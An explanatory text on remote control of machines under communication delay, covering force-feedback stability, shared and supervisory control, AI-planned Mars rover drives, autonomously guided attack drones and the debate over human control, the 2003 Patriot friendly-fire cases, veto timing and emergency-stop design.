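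If the operator's hand and the friction in the handle absorb the extra energy, the operator may notice little. If they absorb too little, which is more likely with a light grip, the handle rebounds, the arm copies the rebound, and the swings can grow until the arm repeatedly hits the surface.

Force feedback can work well when the delay is short. In the German experiment ROKVISS, which ran from 2004 to 2010, operators controlled a robot arm outside the International Space Station with high-quality force feedback. *Telerobotics* (2016), a handbook chapter that Günter Niemeyer co-wrote, reports that a direct radio link kept the delay at about 20 milliseconds.

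### Passivity and wave variables

Designers can prevent these swings without knowing what the arm will touch if they make sure that no part of the system creates energy. A system is **passive** if, at every moment,

energy given out so far ≤ energy taken in so far + energy stored at the start.

Objects without their own motors, such as a spring or a block of wood, are passive, and people generally interact stably with passive devices. Connecting passive parts gives a passive whole, so a designer can check each part separately. The delayed link is the part that is not passive.

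Niemeyer and Slotine (1991), in *Stable adaptive teleoperation*, solved this problem with **wave variables**, building on work by Anderson and Spong from 1989. Instead of sending the velocity v and the force F directly, the two sides send combinations of them:

u = (b·v + F) / √(2b), w = (b·v − F) / √(2b).

The handle's side sends u to the arm, and the arm's side sends w back. The designer chooses the constant b, the wave impedance. The handle's side can calculate the force from the w it receives and the handle's velocity, and the arm's side can calculate the velocity from u and the measured force.

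The combinations are useful because of what happens when they are squared:

½u² − ½w² = [(b·v + F)² − (b·v − F)²] / (4b) = F·v.

Force times velocity is power, so ½u² is the power travelling to the arm and ½w² is the power travelling back. A link that delays u and w delivers the energy later, but can't deliver more than it received, because the energy still in transit is a sum of squares and can't be negative. This holds for any constant delay, even if the designer doesn't know how long it is. Sending raw velocity and force gives no such guarantee, because the power at each end is then the product of a current value and a delayed one.

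The method that provides this stability also distorts the forces the operator feels. If b is 20 newton-seconds per metre and the hand moves at ten centimetres per second, the handle at first resists with b·v, or 2 newtons, even if the arm is moving through empty space. If the arm offers no resistance and the hand keeps moving at the same speed, the whole wave returns after one round trip and reverses the force, so the handle pulls the hand forward with 2 newtons. After another round trip, it resists again.

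Hard objects also feel soft. If the arm is against a rigid wall and the hand keeps pushing at the same speed, the formulas give a force that rises by 2b·v, or 4 newtons, with every round trip. During a round trip of T seconds the handle moves v·T, so the wall feels like a spring of stiffness

4 N / (v·T) = 2b / T.

With a delay of 20 milliseconds, the stiffness is 2 newtons per millimetre. With a delay of half a second, it is 0.08, which feels more like a cushion than a wall. The designer can restore the original stiffness by raising b to 500, but then the handle resists every new movement at this speed with 50 newtons, about the weight of five kilograms. *Telerobotics* recommends a low b for free movement and a higher one just before contact, which requires a person or a system to recognise that contact is near.

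The arm can also drift from the handle's position. The link transmits velocities, and *Achieving Position Synchronization in Passive Bilateral Teleoperation* (2019) explains that small changes to them add up over time. An error of one millimetre per second becomes six centimetres after a minute.

The simple form of the guarantee fails when the delay varies. If the delay grows from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds over one second, the link stretches 0.9 seconds of signal to fill that second and delivers about 11 per cent more energy than it received. The software then has to weaken the signal to compensate.

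Another method adds damping, a resistance proportional to speed. *Telerobotics* states that, for a constant delay, the damping must exceed half the round-trip delay times the stiffness of the virtual spring that couples the handle and the arm. With a stiffness of one newton per millimetre and a hand speed of ten centimetres per second, this means a drag of at least 1 newton for a delay of 20 milliseconds, and 25 newtons for half a second. The designer has to choose the damping for the longest expected delay, so the handle feels sluggish even when the link is fast. Newer methods track the energy on each side and intervene only when a side is about to release more than it has received.

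For longer delays, software can calculate the force at the operator's end. Jan Smisek developed such a system for delays between 0.1 and 2 seconds. His Delft thesis, *Systematic Framework for Teleoperation with Haptic Shared Control* (Smisek, 2017), describes a local model of the remote surroundings that updates as reports arrive. The operator feels the model's surface without delay, so the system is a predictive display for touch. If the model puts a wall in the wrong place, the operator will feel it there.

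### Shared control

In **shared control**, the operator commands the movement, but software corrects or limits it. Because the software is usually close to the machine, it can respond to a gust or a slipping wheel without waiting for the link. For example, it can keep a robot's grip steady for an hour, or add the movement of a beating heart to a surgeon's commands so the surgeon can work as if the heart were still.

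The software can also act on the operator's side. *Telerobotics* compares its guiding forces to a ruler, which helps people draw a line faster and straighter than they could freehand. Operators can feel which way the software is guiding them and can push against it if they disagree. Smisek found that wrong guidance was much less tiring to overcome when its strength was adjusted to the operator's grip than when it was fixed.

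But the guidance can also hide its own errors. Suppose the software locates a hole slightly too far to the left. It pulls the operator's hand left while the side of the real hole pushes it right. The two forces partly cancel, so the operator feels little resistance even though the peg is jammed. Smisek's analysis and experiments confirmed that guidance and contact forces can interact this way, and he warns that this can be unsafe.

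When software changes a command, the display has to include the change, or the prediction will be wrong. *Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (2021) proposes drawing the car's future position using its onboard controller's plan. A simpler predictor that assumes the car will keep its current speed and steering angle would miss a correction the controller is about to make.

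### A neural network in a remote-controlled car

*A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (Ding and Eskandarian, 2026) combines wave variables with shared control. The operator uses a steering wheel and pedals, and the link carries the signals as wave variables but returns no force to the operator's hands. Software on the vehicle turns the commands into an intended path and speed. A small neural network then helps the vehicle follow them by estimating the effects of wind, slopes and other disturbances during the drive.

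In simulation, the network took 0.03 milliseconds per step. The most elaborate predictive controller in the comparison took about 40 to 75 milliseconds, longer than the 20-millisecond control cycle. That controller often followed the lane more closely than the network did in ordinary lane changes, but it would need a much faster computer to run in real time.

They then tested the system with human operators and a one-tenth-scale car over 4G. Commands took about 100 milliseconds to reach the car, and information took about 300 milliseconds to return. They also tested command delays of 300, 400 and 500 milliseconds. The table shows the largest speed error outdoors at a target speed of 2 metres per second. It also shows the distance between the car's left wheel and the lane border after the car changed lanes in the direction labelled "up", at 1.2 metres per second on a sideways-sloping road.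 A negative distance means the wheel crossed the border.

| Command delay | Speed error, with system | Without | Distance to border, with system | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.4 m/s | 0.6 m/s | 0.28 m | 0.15 m |
| 300 ms | 0.6 m/s | 1.1 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.10 m |
| 400 ms | 0.6 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 0.28 m | −0.10 m |
| 500 ms | 0.6 m/s | 1.3 m/s | 0.27 m | −0.10 m |

With the system, the car stayed in its lane in every condition. The largest lane crossing without it was 15 centimetres, with a delay of 500 milliseconds, both in the laboratory and on the sloping road.

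The differences are large, but each distance is an average of only three trials. At a lower speed on the same slope, the unassisted car had no distance left at 400 milliseconds but 20 centimetres at 500, which suggests considerable chance variation. The tests don't show how much of the benefit came from the neural network. In a separate track test, a conventional controller on the car also kept it close to a constant low speed, so any local controller might have provided part of the improvement. The wave variables may have contributed little, since the operator felt no force that could feed energy back through the hands. Ding and Eskandarian's proof of stability assumes constant delays, but 4G delays vary. They left packet loss and full-sized vehicles for later work.

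### Commands that expire

Software that follows the operator's path accurately doesn't help if the operator chose the path from an outdated picture. Similarly, a delivery robot has to recognise when a command to cross the road has arrived too late.

The sequence numbers that let the robot ignore duplicates also let it reject any command older than the last one it accepted. This isn't enough when a single command arrives late and no newer one has overtaken it. The command therefore also needs a time stamp and an expiry time. The robot carries it out only if

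time of arrival − time stamp ≤ permitted age.

This check requires synchronised clocks. If the robot's clock is two seconds slow, it will accept commands that are two seconds too old. Designers can avoid this requirement by having each command include the robot's own time stamp from the picture the operator was looking at. The robot then compares two readings of its own clock, and the difference is the sum of the video delay, the operator's thinking time and the command delay. This total is the relevant age because the scene began to change when the camera took the picture, not when the operator pressed the button.

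A command's permitted age depends on the situation. Suppose the nearest car is 70 metres away and approaching at 50 km/h, so it will arrive in about five seconds, and the robot needs three seconds to cross. The command must expire within two seconds of the picture, or sooner if the designer wants a safety margin. On a pavement with no traffic, the same robot could accept a command that is half a minute old. If the permitted age is shorter than the usual delay, commands will usually expire before they arrive, so operators can't make such quick decisions over a slow link.

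Prakash's team had the operator's station send time-stamped steering commands 50 times a second. The car held each command until a set time after its time stamp, long enough for 95 per cent of commands to arrive. If most commands took 30 milliseconds and 95 per cent arrived within 60, the car applied commands 60 milliseconds after their time stamps. This made the delay longer but nearly constant, so the predictive display could calculate where the car would be when a command took effect. If no command arrived within a limit of at most 200 milliseconds after the last time stamp, the car made an emergency stop.

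Prakash and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a short, variable delay can be worse than a longer, fixed one, which would support holding commands back to keep the delay constant. Neumeier's simulator study found no consistent harm from variable delay, which seems to weaken that case. But even if drivers cope well with variation, a predictive display works better when the delay is known in advance.

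Commercial services also use expiring commands. May Mobility told Senator Markey in a letter that its controls "prevent the execution of expired or unauthorized commands". The company doesn't reveal how soon a command expires, and it mentions the rule in its answer about cybersecurity. Expiry can also stop an attacker from recording a genuine command and sending it again later, which encryption alone wouldn't necessarily detect. May Mobility's driving software, like Waymo's, also checks every suggestion against current conditions, so it can catch a change that happens before the command expires, provided the car's sensors detect it.

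When a machine rejects an expired command, it should report this to the operator. Otherwise the operator may believe the robot is already crossing and turn to another robot. The report should include a new picture, because the operator needs to decide again rather than resend the old command with a new time stamp.

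## Sending goals instead of movements

A steering command can be out of date within a fraction of a second, but a goal such as "drive to the far end of the car park" may stay valid for several minutes. Operators who send goals therefore need the link less often, because the machine controls its own movements using its sensors. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed this approach, called supervisory control, in 1967. It works with delays that are too long for a predictive display, and even during complete link outages.

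### Levels of command

Commands range from single movements to whole missions, and the higher ones need less contact.

| Command | Example | Contact needed |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | "Turn the wheel three degrees left" | Continuous, in both directions, with very little delay |
| Held motion | "Keep this height, speed and heading" | A new command before the next obstacle, often within seconds |
| Single action | "Pick up this object" | One exchange per action |
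| Waypoint | "Drive to that rock" | One exchange per stretch, often every few minutes |
| Plan | "Visit these ten points in order, and stop if a wheel slips" | One exchange per plan, perhaps once a day |
| Mission goal | "Map this bay by Friday" | Only to change the goal or deal with a surprise |

Operators can add limits at any level, such as a maximum depth or a time by which the machine must return.

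Higher-level commands require more capable software. A vehicle needs little more than a working motor to follow a steering command, but to map a bay it must also recognise rocks and fishing nets. The operator is also less able to predict what the vehicle will do. An operator who asks for a map of the bay doesn't know which way the vehicle will turn next, as they would if they were steering it by hand.

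### The contact-gap rule

A machine must be able to act safely for at least its longest expected gap in contact. In symbols,

S ≥ G,

where S is the time for which the machine can act safely alone and G is the longest expected time between two useful messages from the operator. G includes the signal's travel time, any outage and the time the operator needs to decide. S is the shortest of several times, because the machine may run low on energy, lose track of its position or find that its surroundings no longer match the plan.

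Suppose an underwater vehicle travels at 1.5 metres per second and estimates its position from its speed and heading, since satellite navigation doesn't work under water. The error in the estimate grows by 1 per cent of the distance travelled, and the planned route stays 50 metres clear of the nearest rocks. After 5 kilometres, or about 56 minutes, the error reaches 50 metres and the vehicle could hit the rocks. The plan is safe if the operator can correct the position every half hour, but not if the operator can do so only every two hours. With the longer gap, the operator could choose a route further from the rocks or program the vehicle to surface after 50 minutes for a satellite fix.

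Mars rovers have a similar problem. A rover's position becomes more uncertain the longer it drives without help, according to Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days*. People on Earth then locate it on the map again, which takes a round trip of messages between the planets.

A machine can also stay safe by doing nothing. When the Sun disrupts the link to Mars, for about two weeks every 26 months, rover teams stop sending commands and a parked rover waits. Planned waiting covers only the gaps that designers expect, so the machine still needs a fallback for longer ones.

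### How much waiting a plan saves

Suppose a job on Mars takes twenty moves and each round trip takes 20 minutes. An operator who waits for the result of every move spends

20 × 20 = 400 minutes

waiting, or nearly seven hours. If the operator sends all twenty moves as one plan, the wait is a single round trip of 20 minutes.

The time saved depends on how often the plan fails. If one attempted move in twenty fails, and the machine then stops and requests a new plan, twenty successful moves will involve about one failure on average. The operator therefore waits for about two round trips, or 41 minutes. Sending the moves one at a time would take about 421 minutes at the same failure rate.

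This calculation assumes that the machine detects the failure. If a rover's wheels slip and its software doesn't detect the slip, the rover will make the remaining moves from the wrong place. An operator who checked each move would catch the error after one move.

### Planning a drive on Mars

According to NASA, people have planned rover drives for 28 years by studying images of the terrain and marking waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. They send the plan to the rover, which carries it out alone. Perseverance, the newest rover, can find its own way around obstacles between waypoints. Mark Maimone, a longtime rover driver at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, told IFLScience that over 90 per cent of Perseverance's driving is now autonomous.

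In December 2025, the Perseverance rover made two drives, of 210 and 246 metres, using waypoints chosen by Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. The team gave Claude orbital images and slope data, and it marked hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples and produced a route. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Such checks matter more for a plan than for a single movement, because the rover may have carried out most of the plan before anyone on Earth sees a problem.

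The AI model did its planning on Earth, so it didn't make the rover more independent. It could still shorten the time between useful messages, because human planners also need time to draw up a plan. Two successful drives are too few to show that the model plans as safely as human planners do.

Both the planners and the rover miss some hazards. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again.

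### Underwater vehicles and store-and-forward networks

Slow acoustic links can carry waypoints but not continuous steering. If a waypoint's latitude, longitude and depth take ten bytes in total, a 30-byte message to Brigham Young University's small vehicles could hold three waypoints. Steering by hand with 20 two-byte commands per second would need 40 bytes per second, more than five times what the vehicles' modems can send. Once these vehicles dive, the operator can only abort the mission, so the plan has to be complete beforehand.

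A vehicle that travels further may be out of range even of an acoustic modem for most of its mission. It can still send messages through **store-and-forward networking**, in which each relay keeps a message until the next link opens. Suppose a vehicle can reach a buoy 10 per cent of the time, and the buoy can reach a satellite 10 per cent of the time. If the two links open independently, both are open together only 1 per cent of the time. A buoy that stores messages can receive one while the first link is open and forward it the next time the second is open.

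The stored messages can take hours to arrive. For example, the vehicle might pass the buoy at 9:00 and send a report, which the buoy forwards at 9:40. The operator replies with a new plan at 10:00, but the vehicle doesn't pass the buoy again until 13:00. The vehicle has to be able to act safely for those four hours without a reply, although the signals spent only seconds in transit. By 13:00 the plan may be out of date. The Bundle Protocol, an internet standard for such networks, therefore gives every message a lifetime, after which relays can delete it.

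Mars rovers rely on storage too. An orbiter collects a rover's data when it passes overhead and stores the data until it can send them to Earth.

### Shared and supervisory control compared

Handing more of the work to software can make a job faster even when the link has no noticeable delay. In *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lin, Krishnan and Li (2023) asked 13 people to sort three objects into coloured boxes with a remote arm. Under manual control, participants guided the arm with hand movements throughout. Under shared control, they moved the arm close to each object or box, and software did the precise grasping and placing. Under supervisory control, the software did the whole job while they watched for errors.

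| | Manual | Shared | Supervisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average completion time | 116 s | 83 s | 44 s |
| Workload score from a questionnaire | 65 | 37 | 7 |
| Time spent looking at the task | 71% | 63% | 48% |

Twelve of the 13 preferred supervisory control. They also watched the task less, which could become a problem if the software made a mistake.

In a second round, the researchers introduced one to three errors into each six-action job, making the arm reach for the wrong object or miss its grasp. Participants could switch to manual control to correct an error, but only before the arm completed the action. They failed in 5 of 78 trials with shared control and 7 of 78 with supervisory control, too small a difference to favour either. When errors were frequent, five people preferred manual control and five still preferred supervisory control. Nearly all were more willing to rely on the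 software when its errors were easy to correct.

Lin and colleagues didn't test a delayed link. Delay should make supervisory control more attractive, because the operator sends fewer commands, but it would also make errors harder to handle. The operator would see each error later, have less time to stop it, and then have to correct it by moving and waiting.

### Switching control as the link changes

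Designers can change the level of command during a job. Zhang, Liu and Li (2026), in *TEAR*, describe a system that switches control of a robot arm between a remote human and software on the robot. The software works without the link but sometimes gets stuck, and the human is better at handling surprises.

The system, published in October 2026, makes its decision on the robot, so the decision doesn't depend on the link either. It works in three steps:

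1. It measures the link's latency, jitter and packet loss. It also uses camera images to estimate whether the task is progressing, whether the arm has stalled, whether the gripper is engaged with its target and whether something looks wrong.
2. A small neural network examines the recent history of these measurements, together with the arm's position and who is in control. It estimates whether a human expert would soon hand over control.
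3. If the estimate reaches 0.40, control switches to the other side. The estimate must then fall below 0.30 before another switch is possible, and a minimum waiting time also applies. This stops control from flipping back and forth.

The researchers first tested how a poor link affected a person using a simulated arm to move oranges to a plate. More latency mainly made successful attempts slower, which agrees with the older experiments in which operators could wait out a delay when the scene was motionless. Moderate packet loss had little effect, but severe loss made attempts fail more often.

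They then compared three arrangements in simulation and with a real arm that placed toy ducks on a plate. The network switched every eight seconds among three levels of quality. Round-trip delay was about 50, 250 or 500 milliseconds, jitter about 4, 50 or 100 milliseconds, and packet loss 0, 25 or 100 per cent, so no commands arrived at the worst level.

| | Human only | Software only | Switching |
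|---|---|---|---|
| Success, simulation | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Success, real arm | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Average time, simulation | 15.3 s | 33.4 s | 45.2 s |
| Average time, real arm | 28.3 s | 59.5 s | 63.7 s |
| Share of time under human control, simulation | 100% | 0% | 19.8% |
| Share of time under human control, real arm | 100% | 0% | 27.4% |

The average times cover only successful attempts. Switching allowed some jobs to succeed that the software alone would have failed, but the human alone did at least as well and finished much sooner. When commands stopped arriving, the real arm held its last position and the ducks stayed where they were. The test therefore doesn't show that switching helps a machine that can't wait for the link to recover, such as one in flight.

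The human's time at the controls fell by about 40 per cent, less than the 73 to 80 per cent one might infer from the shares alone. Human control for 19.8 per cent of 45 seconds is about nine seconds, compared with 15 seconds when the human did everything. For the real arm, it is about 17 seconds instead of 28. The human also had to stay available for the rest of the job.

Each success rate comes from only ten attempts, so switching beat the software by three or four jobs. People also supervised the trials with the real arm and made four of the 22 switches manually. In a separate test on recorded jobs, the neural network found only two of the seven moments when an expert had handed over control, and it suggested four handovers that the expert hadn't made.

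The link measurements seem more useful than the camera-based signs. Latency, jitter and loss all rose clearly before experts handed control to the software, but none of the camera-based signs changed significantly before they took it back. However, Zhang and colleagues degraded only the commands, not the video, which would normally suffer as well. The switching rule also doesn't prevent a handover to the human while the link is down, so the neural network has to learn to avoid this from the experts' examples.

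### Drones that finish an attack alone

Attack drones in Ukraine can't hold still until the link recovers, and jamming is often worst near the target, so many of them now steer themselves over the last stretch. CSIS's March 2025 study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes VGI-9, a widely used system that lets a pilot move through several levels of command in one flight. The pilot first steers by hand. If jamming disturbs the link, the pilot can tell the drone to keep its height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jammed zone. When the target appears on the screen, the pilot selects it, and onboard software steers the drone to it. The pilot can still make small corrections if the link works.

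Such systems became common quickly. Pavlov and Hunder reported for Reuters in November 2025 that Ukraine had introduced dozens of them, some installed in thousands of drones, and that Russia used the technology too. A pilot told them that he couldn't have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without it. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites one unnamed defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of these American-made drones in three months, most of them with AI guidance. The figure doesn't show how many hit their targets.

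Another reason for the guidance, besides jamming, is that a steep dive can turn the Hornet's antenna away from the Starlink satellites it communicates through, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*.

The same article quotes a former drone operator who says that a human chooses the target and the software only follows it. The reference work that Rozouvan cites credits the Hornet's system with autonomous "detection" of targets as well. Both descriptions may be accurate, because software can find targets and still leave the choice to a pilot. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the drone model alone how much a human decided in a particular attack.

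Even when a human makes the selection, the software may adjust it. The pilot in the Reuters report said that the system had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and that if he placed his mark from two or three kilometres away, the system would adjust it to the car. This helps when the mark is imprecise, but the software could also select the wrong vehicle if two are close together.

### Do four out of five drones hit?

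CSIS gives a success rate of about 10 to 20 per cent for manually flown drones and 70 to 80 per cent for those with onboard guidance. Several interviewees from the Ukrainian military and drone companies agreed on these figures, but the figures weren't measured in a controlled trial, and the companies have an interest in a high number. In 2024, a Ukrainian official had already predicted a hit rate of around 80 per cent for AI-guided drones, according to a Reuters report in The Christian Science Monitor. The CSIS estimate may reflect experience, or it may repeat an earlier expectation.

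The comparison depends on the pilots' skill. The same official said most manual units had a hit rate of 30 to 50 per cent, while new pilots' rates were as low as 10 per cent. For a skilled pilot, guidance would roughly double the hit rate instead of raising it four- or fivefold.

The hit rate also depends on which flights are counted. Suppose half of all drones get close enough to select a target, and 80 per cent of those hit it. Only 40 per cent of all launched drones then succeed, but a manufacturer could truthfully advertise 80. A hit also may not destroy the target, because the software often can't aim at a tank's weakest point. CSIS adds that one or two drones now do what used to take eight or nine, but this isn't separate evidence, because it is roughly what the two hit rates imply.

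Guidance probably helps, because it works without a link in the final seconds. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes an intercepted video of a drone that continued its attack after losing its signal. But Militarnyi's *American Hornet* mentions misses in which the automatic system failed to account for small obstacles, and people in the industry told Reuters that performance depends on conditions. A fair test would assign similar pilots and targets to drones with and without guidance, and count every launch.

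### Is approval before launch enough?

A drone that follows a target for a few seconds after losing contact is acting on a decision its operator has just made. The Hornet's cameras typically pick up a target at 300 to 500 metres, according to Militarnyi. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* gives its speed as 200 km/h, so it covers that distance in five to nine seconds. If the same drone flew 200 kilometres to an area and looked for a target there by itself, the operator's approval would be an hour old when it arrived.

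Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the American policy on autonomous weapons, argues that humans can exercise their judgement before launch. In his example, a commander authorises an attack on enemy aircraft where communications don't work, and an operator launches a future missile that finds its target with image-recognition software. Nobody can call the missile back, but the same is true of some existing radar-guided missiles, and Horowitz considers the commander responsible in both cases. He also argues that the United States may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, so weapons that depend on a link may be useless there.

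Critics answer that approving an attack based on old information does not give a person control over what happens later. By the time of the attack, a bus may have stopped beside the target or soldiers may have surrendered. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Control, as Human Rights Watch describes it, includes both a mental judgement and the physical act needed to prevent harm, so a commander whose link has failed can still make the judgement but cannot carry out the act.

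How quickly an approval becomes outdated depends on where the system is operating. If something relevant changes at random about once an hour on average, the chance of a change is about 0.25 per cent within nine seconds and 63 per cent within an hour. Such changes may be rare over open sea, but on a busy road they may come every minute.

Horowitz's best reply is that critics hold autonomous weapons to a higher standard than ordinary ones. An artillery shell also lands some time after the decision to fire, and no one can stop it in flight. He adds that autonomy is easier to justify in "clean" surroundings, where little can confuse the software, and he expects an autonomous tank to need much more human oversight than a missile that attacks aircraft.

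Critics' best reply to the comparison with a shell is that a gunner chooses where the shell will land and can check beforehand what is there, while a commander who sends out a weapon to search chooses only a description, such as "enemy bomber", and the software selects an object that matches it. Military analyst Oleksii Hetman says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the software compares camera images with stored examples but doesn't understand the situation as an operator does. Another expert in the article warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops.

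Unreliable links explain why an army would want such weapons, but they don't show whether an earlier decision was good enough for the situation at the moment of attack. Holding a commander responsible afterwards may encourage more careful decisions, but gives the commander no way to stop a mistaken attack.

### Limits on time, area and targets

A compromise would let the human approve an attack in advance, but only within limits that keep the approval close to what the human knew when giving it. A time limit reduces how much can change after the decision. An area limit confines the attack to places the human has checked. A limit on target types excludes objects that software easily confuses with civilian ones.

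Suppose a weapon searches 20 square kilometres for military lorries for an hour and comes across 100 civilian lorries. If the software mistakes one civilian lorry in a hundred for a military one, it will make an average of one mistake per mission. If the weapon is limited to one square kilometre and five minutes, it might come across only two civilian lorries, which would reduce the average to 0.02 mistakes per mission, or one in fifty missions. Restricting the targets to warships would lower the error rate itself, because few civilian vessels look like warships.

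The machine can enforce these limits without a link, but it needs a clock and reliable position data. Jamming can disrupt satellite navigation along with the link, so a drone might leave its permitted area without detecting it. *IEEE Spectrum*'s "How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming" describes drones that navigate by landmarks instead, which could help. A time limit is more robust because a timer can end the mission wherever the drone is.

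Both sides already support parts of this approach. Human Rights Watch, for example, welcomed the limits on time and area in the 2023 American directive. They disagree about whether such limits should be binding international law and whether any weapon may select people as targets. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) calls for a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict all others.

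When the countries that belong to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons met in Geneva in November 2026, more than 100 states wanted a new treaty, and Ukraine was among those that supported or would accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). But decisions require consensus, and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. The countries agreed only that experts should spend two years developing an international instrument and recommend whether to make it legally binding.

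## Vetoes, approvals and stop commands

Limits set in advance cannot cover every mistake, so operators also need a way to stop a machine that has begun to act wrongly. They can veto an action, refuse to approve it or press a stop button. Each method fails if the warning comes too late, the operator misjudges the warning or the command has no effect.

### The veto condition

A veto can prevent harm only if

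t_detect + t_deliver + t_decide + t_return + t_stop < W.

Here W is the veto window, which closes when the harm becomes irreversible. The left side is the sum of the times for detection, delivery to the human, the decision, the command's return and stopping.

Suppose a delivery robot starts rolling towards a road and will be in the path of a car in four seconds. Its software takes 0.5 seconds to raise an alert, the link takes 0.2 seconds in each direction, the operator needs 1.5 seconds to respond and the brakes need 0.6 seconds. The total is 3 seconds, so the robot stops in time. If the operator is looking at another robot and needs 3 seconds to respond, the total rises to 4.5 seconds. Even a link with no delay would only reduce it to 4.1 seconds, which is still too long.

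Designers can also lengthen the window. The robot could pause at the kerb before every crossing, and an email program could hold each outgoing message for 30 seconds. Making an action reversible helps even more. If deleted files stay in a trash folder for a month, the owner has that long to restore any deleted by mistake.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a human with plenty of time can still make the wrong decision.

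### The Patriot misidentifications of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks incoming missiles and aircraft by radar and shoots them down. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Humans decided to fire in both cases.

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. Its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official British inquiry, explains that these criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The inquiry board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The battery also sent the aircraft an automatic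 "friend or foe" query, but the Tornado's transponder didn't answer, probably because its power supply had failed. The aircrew had no warning of the failure. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them and fired.

The crew had about one minute to decide, far longer than a radio message takes. If they had asked headquarters for advice, and the question and the reply had each taken five seconds, an instant link would have given them ten more seconds to look at the same wrong symbol. They did not meet the detection part of the veto condition, because nothing on their screen indicated an error.

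The board believed that the computer would have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed, so waiting would probably have helped. But the army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. Such training makes sense against a real missile, since a crew that waits too long may die. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigators found the crew had followed existing procedures.

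A better link might still have helped by carrying different information. The battery's communications equipment was on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace, and they hadn't loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought a wider picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

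However, the second case shows that sharing information can also make people more certain of a mistake. On 2 April, a Patriot battery in Iraq mistook a U.S. Navy F/A-18 for a missile and told a command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. If two batteries each misidentify 1 per cent of friendly aircraft independently, both will be wrong about the same aircraft only once in 10,000 cases. But if the same feature of a flight path misleads both, the second report adds almost no evidence, and a faster link between them would only spread the error sooner.

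False alarms were also likely because there were so many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements with enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. If the system had recognised every missile and misidentified only one flight in 5,000, it would have produced about eight false warnings alongside the nine real ones. A crew that trusted every warning would have been wrong almost half the time.

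The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training. The displays and training are essential because the operators who fired on the Tornado already had control but had no reason to doubt the computer. More control could slow the response to a heavy missile attack, which the army had designed the automatic procedures to handle. Those procedures had succeeded in at least eight of the nine engagements against ballistic missiles.

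### Emergency stops

A human's command to stop a machine shouldn't depend on the part that has failed. An **out-of-band stop** halts a machine without passing through the channel or software it is meant to interrupt. Pulling out the plug is a simple example.

On a factory machine, the red emergency button usually opens an electrical circuit instead of sending a message to the control program. The motors can run only while current flows through this circuit, so a broken wire also stops them. Engineers often build two such circuits and add a monitor that compares them. If a switch in one circuit sticks, the other still stops the machine, and the monitor prevents a restart until someone repairs the fault. The button stays down until a person releases it, and releasing it doesn't restart the machine.

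Cutting a machine's power immediately isn't always safe. A heavy flywheel, for example, would keep turning because its motor would no longer have the power to brake it. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore allows an emergency stop to brake the machine under power before cutting the power.

A wireless stop button has no wired circuit to the machine, and a "stop" message could get lost. The operator's handset therefore sends a constant heartbeat signal that permits the machine to run, and pressing the button ends it. A separate receiver on the machine cuts the power when it has received no valid signal for a set time. The machine therefore also stops if the handset's battery runs out, the signal is jammed or the operator walks out of range. Each handset needs its own code, because otherwise one machine's handset could keep another machine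 running.

The time limit adds to the stopping distance. A robot moving at 2 metres per second with a half-second limit travels one metre before it begins to brake. If it then slows by 2 metres per second every second, it needs another metre to stop. A person less than two metres ahead is therefore in danger, even if the operator presses the button at once.

### The cost of needless stops

A machine that stops whenever its signal disappears will often stop for no good reason. Suppose a needless stop costs $20 in lost work and an accident costs $200,000. Stopping during an outage is then worthwhile if the chance of an accident without the stop is more than

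20 / 200,000 = 1 in 10,000.

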